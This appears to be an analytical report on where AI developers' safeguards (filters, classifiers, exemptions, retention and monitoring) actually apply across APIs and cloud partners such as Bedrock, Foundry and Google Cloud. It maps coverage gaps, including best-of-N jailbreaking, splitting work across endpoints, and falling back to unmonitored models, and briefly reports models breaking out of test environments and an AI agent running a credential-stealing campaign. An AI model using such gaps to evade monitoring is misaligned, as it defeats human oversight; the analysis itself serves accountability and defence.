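Google's developer documentation is much more exact about scope than its cards. On the Gemini API, Google always blocks what it calls core harms, including material that puts children at risk, and developers can't turn these blocks off. The API also has adjustable filters, which let developers set how likely content must be to be harmful before it is blocked. Google gives the example of a game studio that allows more dangerous-sounding dialogue because its characters need it.

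Gemini's adjustable filters are off unless the developer turns them on. Google's reason is "the model's inherent safety", meaning that it expects the trained refusals to be enough for most purposes. *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)* (Future AGI, 2026) lists five filters, for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks, and says they have been off by default since Gemini 2.5. Future AGI sells guardrail software, so it has an interest in pointing out gaps, but Google's documentation confirms the default.

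Deep Think's card mentions "safety filtering", and the Gemini 3 Pro report mentions query filters, but neither statement means that the filters for hate speech or dangerous content are on in a developer's app that uses the default settings. Both may be true of filters that Google runs itself, and a reader could easily assume that they also cover developers' apps.

Google's developer pages can give the same wrong impression. Google writes in its safety guidance that the API "provides built-in safety filters" for problems such as toxic language and hate speech. It uses "built-in" on the settings page for protections nobody can change, though the hate speech filter is adjustable. The two pages agree if "provides" means that the filters are available, but a developer who read only the guidance might think they were running.

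| Protection for Gemini API users | Default | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Present | Google, though the developer's instructions can alter them |
| Blocks on core harms | On | Google |
| Adjustable filters | Off | The developer, for each request |
| Model Armor | Not included | The customer, who has to pay for it |

Model Armor is a separate Google Cloud service that screens prompts and answers for attacks, harmful content and sensitive data. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* presents it as one of several options for customers with enterprise needs, and notes that it adds cost and delay. Model Armor also works with models on other companies' clouds, so it belongs more to a customer's application than to Gemini.

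Developers set the Gemini API's adjustable filters for each request, so two companies, or two features of one company's app, can call the same model with different filters. An outside tester who reports a result for Gemini "via the API" therefore needs to give the filter settings as well.

On Google Cloud, too, some filters are configurable and others are fixed. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes them as a barrier against harmful output that doesn't directly influence the model's behavior, and it directs developers to system instructions for changing that behavior. If a developer moves an application to a different service, the application loses this filtering unless the new service has its own filters, and the system instructions apply only if the developer copies them over.

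Google makes application owners responsible for knowing their users and the harm an application might cause. This division is fair if developers know what Google has left to them, and the settings page tells them. But someone using a Gemini-based tutoring app has no comparable way to find out which filters its developer turned on.

### Monitoring of "consumer products"

In its update on responsible AI, Google writes that it uses automated systems and human reviewers to detect activity suggesting "misuse of our consumer products". Taken literally, this covers the Gemini app but not the API or Google Cloud.

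Google does some monitoring for misuse on the API. Future AGI reports that Google can flag API projects with continuing suspicious activity for manual review, and can suspend or permanently close access for serious violations. The phrase "consumer products" may only describe the subject of the paragraph where it appears, or Google may monitor its consumer products more closely than its other products.

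The same update mentions separate launch reviews for frontier models and for the applications built on them. This makes sense because an application can add risks and safeguards that the model lacks. But a model card probably can't report everything Google decided about a product, since some of those decisions belong to a different review. Google has separate pages for some products. For example, *Our approach to the Gemini app* defines the app as Google's "mobile and web experiences".

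### What changed with Gemini 4

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages, and the safeguards differed between them. Mills (2026) reported on September 30, in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, that Google first gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, adds that these defenders got it without guardrails through Google's Fairwind Program. Argon became generally available on the API on October 13, the same day that Dragan and Popa (2026) set out Google's approach to the model's safety and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

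Google's accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages, compared with 25 for the Gemini 3 Pro report. It has separate sections on safeguards that operate while the model answers, on monitoring and account enforcement after launch, and on trusted access. Unlike the Gemini 3 Pro report, it also has a chapter evaluating the misuse safeguards. That chapter includes "coverage evaluations", but Google divides them into cybersecurity and weapons, so "coverage" probably means the range of harmful requests the safeguards catch, not the range of products they apply to.

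Future AGI describes three layers that Google runs around Argon to stop cyber and biological misuse. Smaller models screen each request together with the conversation so far. Activation probes check the model's internal signals for knowledge related to threats. Monitoring can cut off an agent partway through its work. According to Future AGI, these layers don't cover other Gemini models that a developer uses alongside Argon. A developer who switched from Argon to the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash would therefore lose them while staying on the same API. Similarly, a customer who moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6 Sol may have lost OpenAI's misalignment monitor.

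A developer can also end up on a different model without choosing one. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending API requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Since then, the 3.7 Flash card has not described the model that API customers get when they request 3.7 Flash. The 9.2% attack success rate that Anthropic published for Gemini 3.7 Flash in September doesn't measure that model either.

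Google reported that Argon had the best result of any model on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, with attacks succeeding 0.7% of the time when the attacker had 15 tries. Future AGI's account doesn't specify whether the three layers were on, so the score could describe either Argon as sold, with the layers, or the model's own resistance without them. The second would be more useful for comparing Argon with other models.

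Google released its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in similar stages. It announced the model for vetted defenders on October 28, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its release to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers on November 10. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), a directory entry that summarizes the October announcement, reports that Google measured the cyber scores "without guardrails", including 54.8% on ExploitGym and 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro. If the summary is accurate, these scores describe well what the vetted defenders could do with the model, but not what the public could do with it two weeks later, since Google gave the defenders Argon without guardrails and probably did the same with Carbon.

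Google seems to wait for general release before publishing a model card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of all the company's cards, dates the Argon card to October 13, the day of general availability. Since the index gives the date of the latest update, an earlier version may have existed. An edition of the index with entries up to November 5 has no card for Carbon, although defenders were due to start using it the week before. If Google does wait for the public launch, which is understandable, the users with the fewest filters start work before the card is out.

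### The dispute over short cards

Google's cards used to be much shorter, and critics objected. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without any model card, despite promising transparency at an international summit in Seoul the year before. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming". When a card did appear, Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) added that the next such report would come after the 2.5 series was generally available.

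There is a decent case for this practice, because Google updates its models often. Its index lists cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash between May 19 and September 2, 2026. A long report on each would repeat most of the one before, while readers can quickly see what is new from a short card that refers back to its predecessor. By waiting for general availability, Google also avoids writing at length about a preview that will soon change.

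Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, worried that Google might stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions of a model, such as those adapted for coding or cybersecurity. He pointed out that a fine-tuned model can behave very differently from the original. His concern applies even to refusals trained into the model, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models, claims that the family as a whole "maintain robust Safety metrics" while being more helpful than its predecessors. This can be read as a fair summary of a trend, but it doesn't establish how any one model behaves. It is even less informative about filters, which can differ between models in the same family, as Argon's do.

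Length matters less than either side suggests in showing where safeguards run. The 25-page report on Gemini 3 Pro names no product in its section on mitigations, while a few paragraphs on the settings page cover this for the Gemini API. Google already lists about six channels in each recent card. A second column showing which filters run on each channel by default would add a few lines and would be more useful for this purpose than another 20 pages of capability tests. The column would go out of date as products changed, as the list of channels already does.

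### Models that anyone can host

Meta's card for Llama 4, released the same month, was also short. Fortune reported that it was similar in length and detail to Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that AI safety experts criticized it too.

Meta lets people download Llama 4's weights and run the model themselves, so there is no fixed list of products and endpoints that use it. The trained refusals come with the download, although whoever runs the model can weaken them with further training. Meta offers a separate classifier called Llama Guard, but it protects only the services whose operators install it. Meta can promise an input filter for its own assistant but not for Llama 4 in general, so a claim about filters on Llama needs to name the company that runs them.

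Google's index lists a card for Gemma 4, a downloadable open model, and separate cards for ShieldGemma, a set of safety classifiers. A company that runs Gemma 4 on its own servers gets no filtering from ShieldGemma unless it sets up ShieldGemma too.

xAI's position is closer to that of OpenAI. It offers its model Grok inside the social network X, in a standalone app and website, and through an API. A filter on requests made through X wouldn't necessarily see a request sent through the API, so a safeguard claim about "Grok" needs a named surface as much as one about "Gemini 3 Pro" does. This became a practical question in 2026, when xAI restricted Grok's image editing and users of the standalone app had to find out whether the limits on X applied to them.

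## Exemptions, trusted access and data retention

Two customers can use the same model on the same endpoint and have different safeguards. Developers exempt some customers from filters and agree not to store the traffic of others. System cards mostly describe the default safeguards, so the details of these exceptions are usually in risk reports, help pages and developer documentation.

### Who could skip Anthropic's biology classifiers

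Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February covers three groups that could use Claude without the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons:

- One life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions.
- Claude Gov, a version for US national security customers, could run without the classifiers on classified AWS networks.
- A few hundred other users were exempt.

The 10,000 figure is a ceiling, so it doesn't show how many people at the company worked without the classifiers. If the company used its full allowance, it would account for more than 90% of the exemptions outside government.

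Anthropic grants exemptions to customers who need them for legitimate business purposes, and it vets exempt users manually. In November 2025 it began exempting individuals instead of whole organizations. An organization-wide exemption covers employees who don't need it, such as accountants, so an attacker can use any employee's stolen credentials. With individual exemptions, the attacker needs the credentials of someone who is exempt, such as a virologist. The change helps less at a company with thousands of exempt accounts.

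These exemptions remove the filter but leave the model's trained refusals in place. Claude Gov is different because Anthropic also changed the weights. In February the main Claude Gov model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with light extra training to make it refuse less in classified settings. In Anthropic's tests it cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse, including some for which Anthropic hadn't meant to reduce refusals. Deception and sabotage changed little or not at all.

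So on a classified network, both the filter and the trained refusals could be weaker than they are for the public. Security clearances and closed networks presumably make up for some of this. But Anthropic doesn't control who gets a clearance, and it acknowledges limited visibility into how governments use its models.

Anthropic's safety designations could mislead readers about Claude Gov. Anthropic placed Sonnet 4.5 under AI Safety Level 3, and it gives every derivative of a model the same designation as the original. It lists real-time classifiers first among the protections for that level, so someone who looked up Claude Gov's designation would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the classifiers always ran on it.

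Another, narrower exemption applies to customers who fine-tune Anthropic's less capable models on their own data. Anthropic normally filters that data for harmful material and checks that training hasn't weakened the model's refusals. It turns these checks off in a very limited number of low-risk cases, which it negotiates individually.

A list of exemptions can include only the gaps the developer knows about. When Anthropic published the February report, it hadn't noticed that its biology classifiers had been missing from contractors' platforms for about nine months. It disclosed this in the August report. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, Anthropic also retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low". The February figures therefore included only the people Anthropic had decided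 to exempt, and the number whose traffic went unfiltered was larger.

### What a reader of the system card would learn

The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions exemptions from the biology classifiers only in the phrase "access controls for guard exemptions", which does not indicate how many scientists are exempt.

The card gives much more information about Mythos 5.1 than about the exemptions Anthropic grants to individual customers, such as the life sciences company. The Mythos 5.1 exemption is also easier to notice because it has its own product name, which the individual exemptions lack.

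Information about Claude Gov was even harder to find. Anthropic published an alignment assessment of Sonnet 4.5 in that model's system card, but published no alignment results for the Claude Gov variant before the February risk report. Readers of the Sonnet card had no way to know how much more willing the government version was to help with misuse.

| Question | System cards | February 2026 risk report |
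|---|---|---|
| Are some users exempt from the biology classifiers? | Yes, in one phrase of the Fable 5.1 card | Yes |
| How many? | No figure in that phrase | Up to 10,000 at one company and a few hundred others |
| How does Anthropic choose them? | Refers to the risk report for the reasoning | Legitimate business need and manual vetting |
| How does Claude Gov behave? | No alignment results before the risk report | Cooperates more with apparent misuse |

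The risk report is a reasonable place for this material, because the same exemptions can apply to several models and the list of exempt customers changes between releases. But Anthropic expects to publish a risk report only every three to six months, so the figures can be six months old when someone looks them up. Adding the current number of exempt users to each system card would take one sentence.

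### Programs for vetted users

In June 2026, Anthropic let everyone who already had Claude Mythos Preview upgrade to its successor, Claude Mythos 5, without applying. These first users were mainly cyber defenders and critical infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for securing important software. Anthropic planned to keep adding partners in consultation with the US government, and later to let cybersecurity organizations apply "in a more systematic manner".

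For biology, Anthropic planned to enroll a small number of researchers from life science organizations, in both basic research and work closer to treatments, and expected some of them to get access within weeks. In August, it was still promising this access and acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. By the release of version 5.2 in November, organizations could apply through separate verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

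OpenAI's programs for vetted users are Trusted Access and Daybreak. In its September 1 post on Astra, OpenAI said that a small group of alpha testers would get access for advanced cyber work at launch, and that Daybreak Blue would then extend it to more defenders.

| Access | What it unlocks | Who gets it | Surfaces named in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 for cybersecurity | Work that the cyber classifiers block | Glasswing partners, then other vetted organizations | None |
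| Mythos-class access for biology | Work that the biology and chemistry classifiers block; the cyber classifiers stay on | A small number of life science researchers | None |
| Daybreak Blue for Astra | Advanced cyber work that the default safeguards block | Defenders, after the alpha testers | None |

Neither company's announcement gives the criteria applicants must meet. "Vetted" could therefore mean a quick identity check or a long review of an organization's staff and security, and outsiders can't judge how well the programs keep attackers out. The companies could safely describe the kind of evidence they ask for, though publishing every detail might help impostors.

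It is also hard to tell where vetted users can use their access. Anthropic's help page on its most capable models, *Covered Models*, lists the Claude apps, Anthropic's developer platform, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry for each Fable model, but only "approved partners" for each Mythos model. A hospital that does all its computing on Bedrock couldn't tell from this whether the life sciences program would be useful to it.

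Vetted users probably still face some blocks. Fable 5 launched with a third group of classifiers aimed at distillation, the large-scale use of a model's answers to train a competitor. Anthropic didn't include these classifiers among the safeguards it planned to lift for cyber defenders or biologists, so they presumably still run on Mythos.

OpenAI also tightens safeguards for accounts that it considers higher risk. It applies stricter refusals to them and has given its monitoring systems more context for those users, to catch abuse that the systems might otherwise miss. Astra's safeguards on the same surface can therefore be looser for a Daybreak user than for an ordinary customer, and tighter for a higher-risk account.

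Outside testing organizations are another exception, because some of them work with pre-release models that have reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it asked all of these organizations to commit to a set of best practices after Claude models broke into real computer systems from third-party test environments. Few people have this access, but they use the newest models, sometimes before a system card exists.

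### What zero data retention removes

Real-time filters still apply to customers with zero data retention, because a blocking classifier can stop an answer before anything is stored. Later review needs a record, so a bank with zero data retention and no exemption gets every real-time block but leaves little to review. An exempt biologist whose traffic Anthropic stores gets fewer blocks, but Anthropic has a full record to review.

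Keeping a record of requests matters because some attacks cannot be detected from any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt until one succeeds. If each version independently has a 0.5% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. A system that can compare requests could detect the series early, which a filter that judges each request separately cannot do.

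Real campaigns can be spread out even more. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation that Anthropic described in September. In that operation, which targeted roughly 50 organizations, an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Under zero data retention, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its usage policy, according to its help article on these agreements. It could therefore notice an account that triggers hundreds of flags, even without the text. If its automated systems flag a session, it may also keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. It doesn't keep the traffic that nothing flagged, which would include the one variation that got through.

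Anthropic's view of monitoring after the fact seems to have changed. In May 2025 it argued that such monitoring can outperform real-time filters because it is less constrained by time and computing power. By February 2026, Anthropic had "de-emphasized" it for biological and chemical weapons because the results weren't actionable enough. Yet in June it made data retention a condition of using Fable 5. These positions are compatible if the June policy was mainly about cyberattacks, which are more likely to involve many sessions and accounts. Still, the February comment is a reason not to assume that storing traffic always leads to useful review.

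Zero data retention covers only some products and features, and customers can use others without noticing that they aren't covered. The older form of the arrangement covers the main Claude API, Claude Code when used with API keys, and the versions of Claude that Anthropic itself runs on AWS and Google Cloud. It doesn't cover consumer plans or the ordinary chat interface in Claude Enterprise. Even on the API, Anthropic stores uploaded files and batch jobs under its standard policies, and in most cases it doesn't block customers with zero data retention from using these features.

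### The 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, "on both first- and third-party surfaces". Anthropic's help page for these models states, "These policies follow the model." Unlike most claims about filters, the retention requirement expressly includes partners' clouds.

The rule changed little for most people, because Anthropic was already storing the conversations of consumer users and of companies that use Claude's chat interface. Organizations with zero data retention had to turn storage on before they could use Fable 5.

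| Route to Fable | What an organization with zero data retention had to do | Where the stored data goes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Turn on retention for a chosen workspace | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | The same | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Turn on retention in Bedrock | Stays in AWS |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Turn on retention in Google Cloud | Stays in Google Cloud |
| Microsoft Foundry | Use a separate Azure subscription | Anthropic is the data processor |

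Anthropic enforces its retention rule in software on its own API. If an organization's settings don't allow retention, a request to Fable 5 returns an error. This is stronger evidence of coverage than a sentence in a policy, because customers can test it. An organization can also turn on retention in one workspace without changing the others.

Anthropic says that none of its staff can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. It has also promised not to train new models on the data.

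The data retention requirement covered "all traffic" for less than three months. On September 1, Anthropic announced that eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention while it prepared an alternative, and it later added Fable 5.2. The exception is for customers' own internal business applications, although some products built on Claude may extend it to their business customers. Anthropic says the exception affects only the storage and review of data, and that real-time classifiers "continue to apply to all traffic".

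Anyone relying on the June announcement would now overestimate how much Fable traffic Anthropic can review. The company hasn't published how many customers have the temporary exception. It doesn't extend the exception to Mythos, which makes sense because later review matters most for users with the fewest real-time blocks.

### Monitoring in the customer's own cloud

The alternative is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic designed with more than 100 customers, many of them in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare. Some of these businesses are under strict rules about who may see their data, so a promise that Anthropic's reviewers would be careful didn't solve their problem. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and Pogorelec's report on the later beta, the system works like this:

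1. The customer's prompts and Claude's answers go into storage in the customer's own cloud account, where the customer can encrypt them with its own keys.
2. Automated systems analyze a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen credentials.
3. If they find a worrying pattern, they create a record for the customer's security team. Anthropic calls this record a Safety Case, but it is an alert, not an argument that a model is safe to release. It contains no prompts or answers.
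4. The customer's own staff investigate. Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards offers customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as separate options, so two customers who use it may have different arrangements.

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if someone has stolen an employee's login or if an agent has started breaking into internal databases, and its security team can investigate faster than Anthropic could. Alerts are a weaker safeguard when the customer is misusing the model, because they go to the organization responsible. Large regulated companies are unlikely to run cyberattacks, which limits this risk, and the real-time filters still screen individual requests. But Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement whether it also receives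 a signal that would let it suspend an account.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported on August 19 that OpenAI was testing a similar system, Private Safety Processing, with early customers. This system also looks for misuse across related interactions, but it sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying prompts or answers. The data can stay on the customer's infrastructure or with OpenAI under keys that the customer controls. OpenAI would still learn of possible misuse at a customer, even if the customer didn't want it to. OpenAI planned a wider rollout and a technical paper for September.

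Anthropic promised customers on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure "equivalent controls" that would work the same way as on its own services. So far this is only a description of the design, and no published test results support it. On Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud company operates the safeguards, so whether they are equivalent depends partly on how well each company runs them. Anthropic's table of API features that work with the new arrangement covers only its own API.

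The rollout is also incomplete. In September, Anthropic listed seven products and platforms that would support the system. Pogorelec reported on November 25 that a public beta was available on four of them: the Claude Platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Microsoft Foundry was "coming soon". The other two, Claude Code and Claude Enterprise, weren't on the November list, although Claude Code may be covered when it runs through one of the four platforms.

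Customers who adopt the system on Anthropic's API also lose some features. According to Anthropic's documentation from early December, the API then rejects new batch jobs, and Anthropic's hosted service for running agents doesn't start sessions. A company that needs either feature with Fable would have to keep a separate workspace, whose data Anthropic would hold for the ordinary 30 days.

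## Cloud-partner endpoints

When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud company, that company may run the servers, store the traffic and hold the customer's account. So a developer can accurately describe a safeguard for its own API and still leave cloud customers unsure whether the safeguard covers them.

Developers are clearer about where they sell their models. In June 2026, Anthropic listed Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry among the platforms offering Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's leading models reached Bedrock around the same time, which was a month after OpenAI revised its exclusive cloud arrangement with Microsoft, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). GPT-6 Astra became generally available there on September 8, as AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced.

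### Who runs the model and who sees the traffic

Two products on the same cloud can have nearly the same name but different operators. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains that Anthropic operates that service, while AWS handles logins and billing. On Bedrock, AWS operates the servers and processes the data, and Anthropic recommends it to organizations that need AWS to be the only company doing so. Google Cloud also sells Claude in two forms, which it labels "Google managed" and "Anthropic managed".

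Model developers can't access the systems that run their models on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* states that Anthropic's staff have no access to the infrastructure. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that AWS keeps a separate deployment account for each developer's models and that the developer can't access it.

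In Microsoft Foundry, one company can own the machines while another operates the model. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that customers can choose between an Azure-hosted and an Anthropic-hosted version of Claude, and that Azure's infrastructure handles the whole request for the Azure-hosted version. But Microsoft writes that Anthropic runs the model and is the data processor. By contrast, Microsoft itself hosts OpenAI's models in Foundry, and says they don't interact with any service that OpenAI operates.

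| Route | Who operates the model | Who processes prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Presumably Anthropic |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI models in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft |
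| OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |

Anthropic can install a new classifier itself where it operates the model, as in Foundry, but it needs the cloud company's cooperation on Bedrock and the Google-managed service. A general claim about Claude's filters is therefore somewhat safer to rely on in Foundry than on Bedrock, unless Amazon confirms that the claim covers Bedrock.

### A request to Claude Fable 5.1

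Suppose a security engineer sends Fable 5.1 a screenshot of a crash and asks for a working exploit. The table shows what happens to that request on Anthropic's API and on Bedrock, based on AWS documentation from early November 2026, just before Fable 5.2 came out.

| Stage | Claude API | Amazon Bedrock | Safeguard on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention check | Error unless the workspace allows storage | Error unless the customer has allowed review by AWS | Replaced by AWS's own |
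| Trained refusals | In the weights | In the weights | Same |
| Cyber and biology classifiers | Present | Present | Same type; version and operator unclear |
| Fallback | A setting in the request | The customer resends the request | Set up by the customer |
| Check for child abuse images | Anthropic's, if "first-party services" includes the API | AWS's | Replaced by AWS's own |
| Review of stored traffic | Anthropic | AWS | Replaced by AWS's own |
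| Suspension of the account | Anthropic | AWS | Replaced by AWS's own |

The classifiers are the most important safeguard for this request, and their presence is well documented. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* says that the model "includes blocking classifiers for dual-use content in cybersecurity and life sciences". The instructions for resending refused requests only implied this. Refusals also arrive in the same form as on Anthropic's API.

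Billing is another sign that the two systems match. Anthropic charges for biology requests blocked before the model produces any output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It doesn't charge for cyber requests blocked at that stage, because the cyber classifier has more false alarms. Anthropic says these rules apply on every platform, and AWS says that billing for a refusal depends on its category.

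None of this shows that both endpoints run the same version of a classifier. Anthropic's August biology update reached its own products before it reached the cloud platforms. AWS doesn't say who runs the classifiers on Bedrock. Since Anthropic's staff can't access the servers, AWS presumably runs software that Anthropic supplies. Anthropic would then depend on AWS to find out if that software stopped working.

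Anthropic claims to detect child sexual abuse images only on its "first-party services", but Bedrock has its own automated check for them in inputs and outputs, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS doesn't specify whether this check uses hash matching. It may block the request, review the image and report it to NCMEC. Any such reports would presumably be missing from Anthropic's totals.

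### Later review on Bedrock

AWS stores all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, unless the customer has a temporary exception. Automated systems analyze the stored traffic, and AWS staff may read what classifiers flag. AWS doesn't share the stored text with Anthropic.

This arrangement is newer than the model. In June, InfoQ (2026) quoted AWS's warning that data from customers who opted in to retention would leave "AWS's data and security boundary". AWS then required the `provider_data_share` setting, which let it pass traffic to developers. By November, AWS's *Data retention* described that setting as a legacy option that no longer causes sharing, and AWS had replaced it with `aws_review`. Someone relying on the June documentation would now be wrong about which company might read their prompts.

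Anthropic's contract terms are broader than AWS's current practice. An archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allows Anthropic to retain and review data from its most capable models and includes a clause on data from cloud platforms. These terms fit Foundry, where Anthropic processes the data, better than Bedrock.

Keeping the data with AWS protects customers' privacy, but if an attacker splits a job between the Claude API and Bedrock, neither Anthropic nor AWS has the full record. They could still compare account names or flags, but AWS's documentation on abuse detection doesn't mention them doing so.

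Fallback creates another gap in the stored records. AWS lists Opus 4.8 as a permitted fallback for Fable 5.1, but it doesn't store Opus 4.8 traffic, whatever setting the customer chooses. If Fable refuses the engineer's request and the engineer resends it to Opus 4.8, AWS keeps the refused request but not the conversation that follows. Opus 4.8 is less capable, which limits the danger, but reviewers couldn't see the conversation in which the engineer may have got some help.

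AWS can act against a customer without Anthropic's involvement. If its systems detect a possible violation, AWS may email the account holder for an explanation, and it can suspend access to one model or all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the terms or doesn't reply. On a page that expressly covers third-party clouds, Anthropic says its own "enforcement systems continue to apply to all traffic", but it doesn't explain there how it would enforce anything against a Bedrock customer whose account AWS holds. Anthropic might ask AWS to act, or withdraw permissions it grants directly.

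### A request to GPT-6 Astra

A developer could ask an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to clean up a company's shared files through either OpenAI's API or Bedrock. There are far more OpenAI safeguards for which it is unclear whether they apply when the developer uses Bedrock.

| Safeguard | OpenAI's API | Amazon Bedrock | Safeguard on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the weights | In the weights | Same |
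| Stricter refusals for higher-risk accounts | OpenAI assesses the account | AWS holds the account | Unclear |
| Biology and cyber monitors | "All conversations" | A classifier flags some traffic | Unclear |
| Misalignment monitor | Covers the Responses API | No confirmed coverage | Unclear |
| Review of stored traffic | OpenAI | AWS, for flagged traffic | Replaced by AWS's own |
| Suspension of the account | OpenAI | AWS | Replaced by AWS's own |

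The misalignment monitor matters most for this task because it checks for destructive changes that nobody requested. OpenAI states in its system card that the monitor covers the Responses API. Bedrock also has a Responses API, and InfoQ reported that GPT-5.5 is accessible through it. A Bedrock developer could easily think OpenAI's statement includes Bedrock's API, when OpenAI may have meant only its own.

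The card lists Codex and ChatGPT Work as monitored, but customers can configure both apps to run Astra on Bedrock, where AWS runs the model. Using an OpenAI app therefore also doesn't guarantee that a session is monitored. To monitor that traffic, OpenAI would need to receive the agent's reasoning and actions from the app, or AWS would need to run the monitor itself. Until one of the companies confirms that either arrangement is in place, a customer would be wise to assume that the agent won't pause automatically.

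There is better evidence that some misuse filter runs on OpenAI's models. AWS keeps "classifier-flagged traffic" from them for up to 30 days, so a classifier must be checking that traffic. However, AWS describes this as offline detection, which can find abuse afterward but can't block an answer. AWS also doesn't keep unflagged traffic for this purpose. *Take on your most ambitious work with GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock*, an AWS post republished by HKU SPACE, says that "model-level safeguards" work alongside Bedrock's controls. That phrase could include OpenAI's real-time filters or refer only to trained refusals.

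OpenAI's cyber safeguards seem to vary by customer on Bedrock, as they do on its own products. In August, Amazon announced that eligible Bedrock customers could get Daybreak Blue, which it described as GPT-5.6 Sol "with safeguards calibrated for defensive cybersecurity work". Ordinary Sol customers on Bedrock therefore presumably have some stricter cyber safeguard, though Amazon's description doesn't establish whether it is a filter or a trained refusal.

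### Microsoft's default filters and Google's partner models

Microsoft has a general-purpose content filter that is separate from anything the model developers supply. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* covers models that customers deploy through a serverless API, which Microsoft hosts. By default, the filter screens prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It blocks text that it rates medium or high in severity. For image models, it also blocks content that it rates low.

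These four categories overlap very little with the developers' own filters. A request for malware doesn't clearly belong to any of them. The violence category includes weapons, so some questions about biological weapons might trigger it, but it mainly concerns physical injury and threats. Microsoft also offers a check for agents whose tool calls don't fit the user's request, which resembles OpenAI's misalignment monitor but isn't one of the four default categories.

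Customers can turn the filter off for a single deployment when they create it or later on its settings page. They can also lose filtering unintentionally by calling the model through an interface other than Microsoft's Model Inference API, where filtering is off unless they add it themselves. Two teams in one company could therefore use the same deployed model, one with filtering and one without.

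Claude in Foundry probably doesn't get these default filters, because Microsoft's page covers models "sold by Azure" and Tech Wire Asia reported that Anthropic remains the seller of Claude. Customers call Claude through Anthropic's Messages API, not the Model Inference API. OpenAI's models on Azure have had tighter rules. In 2025, customers needed Microsoft's approval to turn off those models' content filters completely or to opt out of abuse monitoring.

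For serverless models, Microsoft processes the prompts and answers and doesn't share them with the model's developer. Microsoft says its filter works in real time and that the models store nothing. Because the developer can't review how people use a model hosted this way, its claims about later monitoring shouldn't be read as covering those customers.

Google's approach leaves more of the monitoring to the customer. On the Google-managed service, requests go to Google's endpoints, and Google's terms govern the data. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* recommends that customers use Google's logging service and keep at least 30 days of logs, partly to investigate possible misuse. Customers could ignore this advice for most Claude models, but Fable also has Anthropic's mandatory retention period. Google also promotes its Model Armor screening service to Claude customers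 as an additional product.

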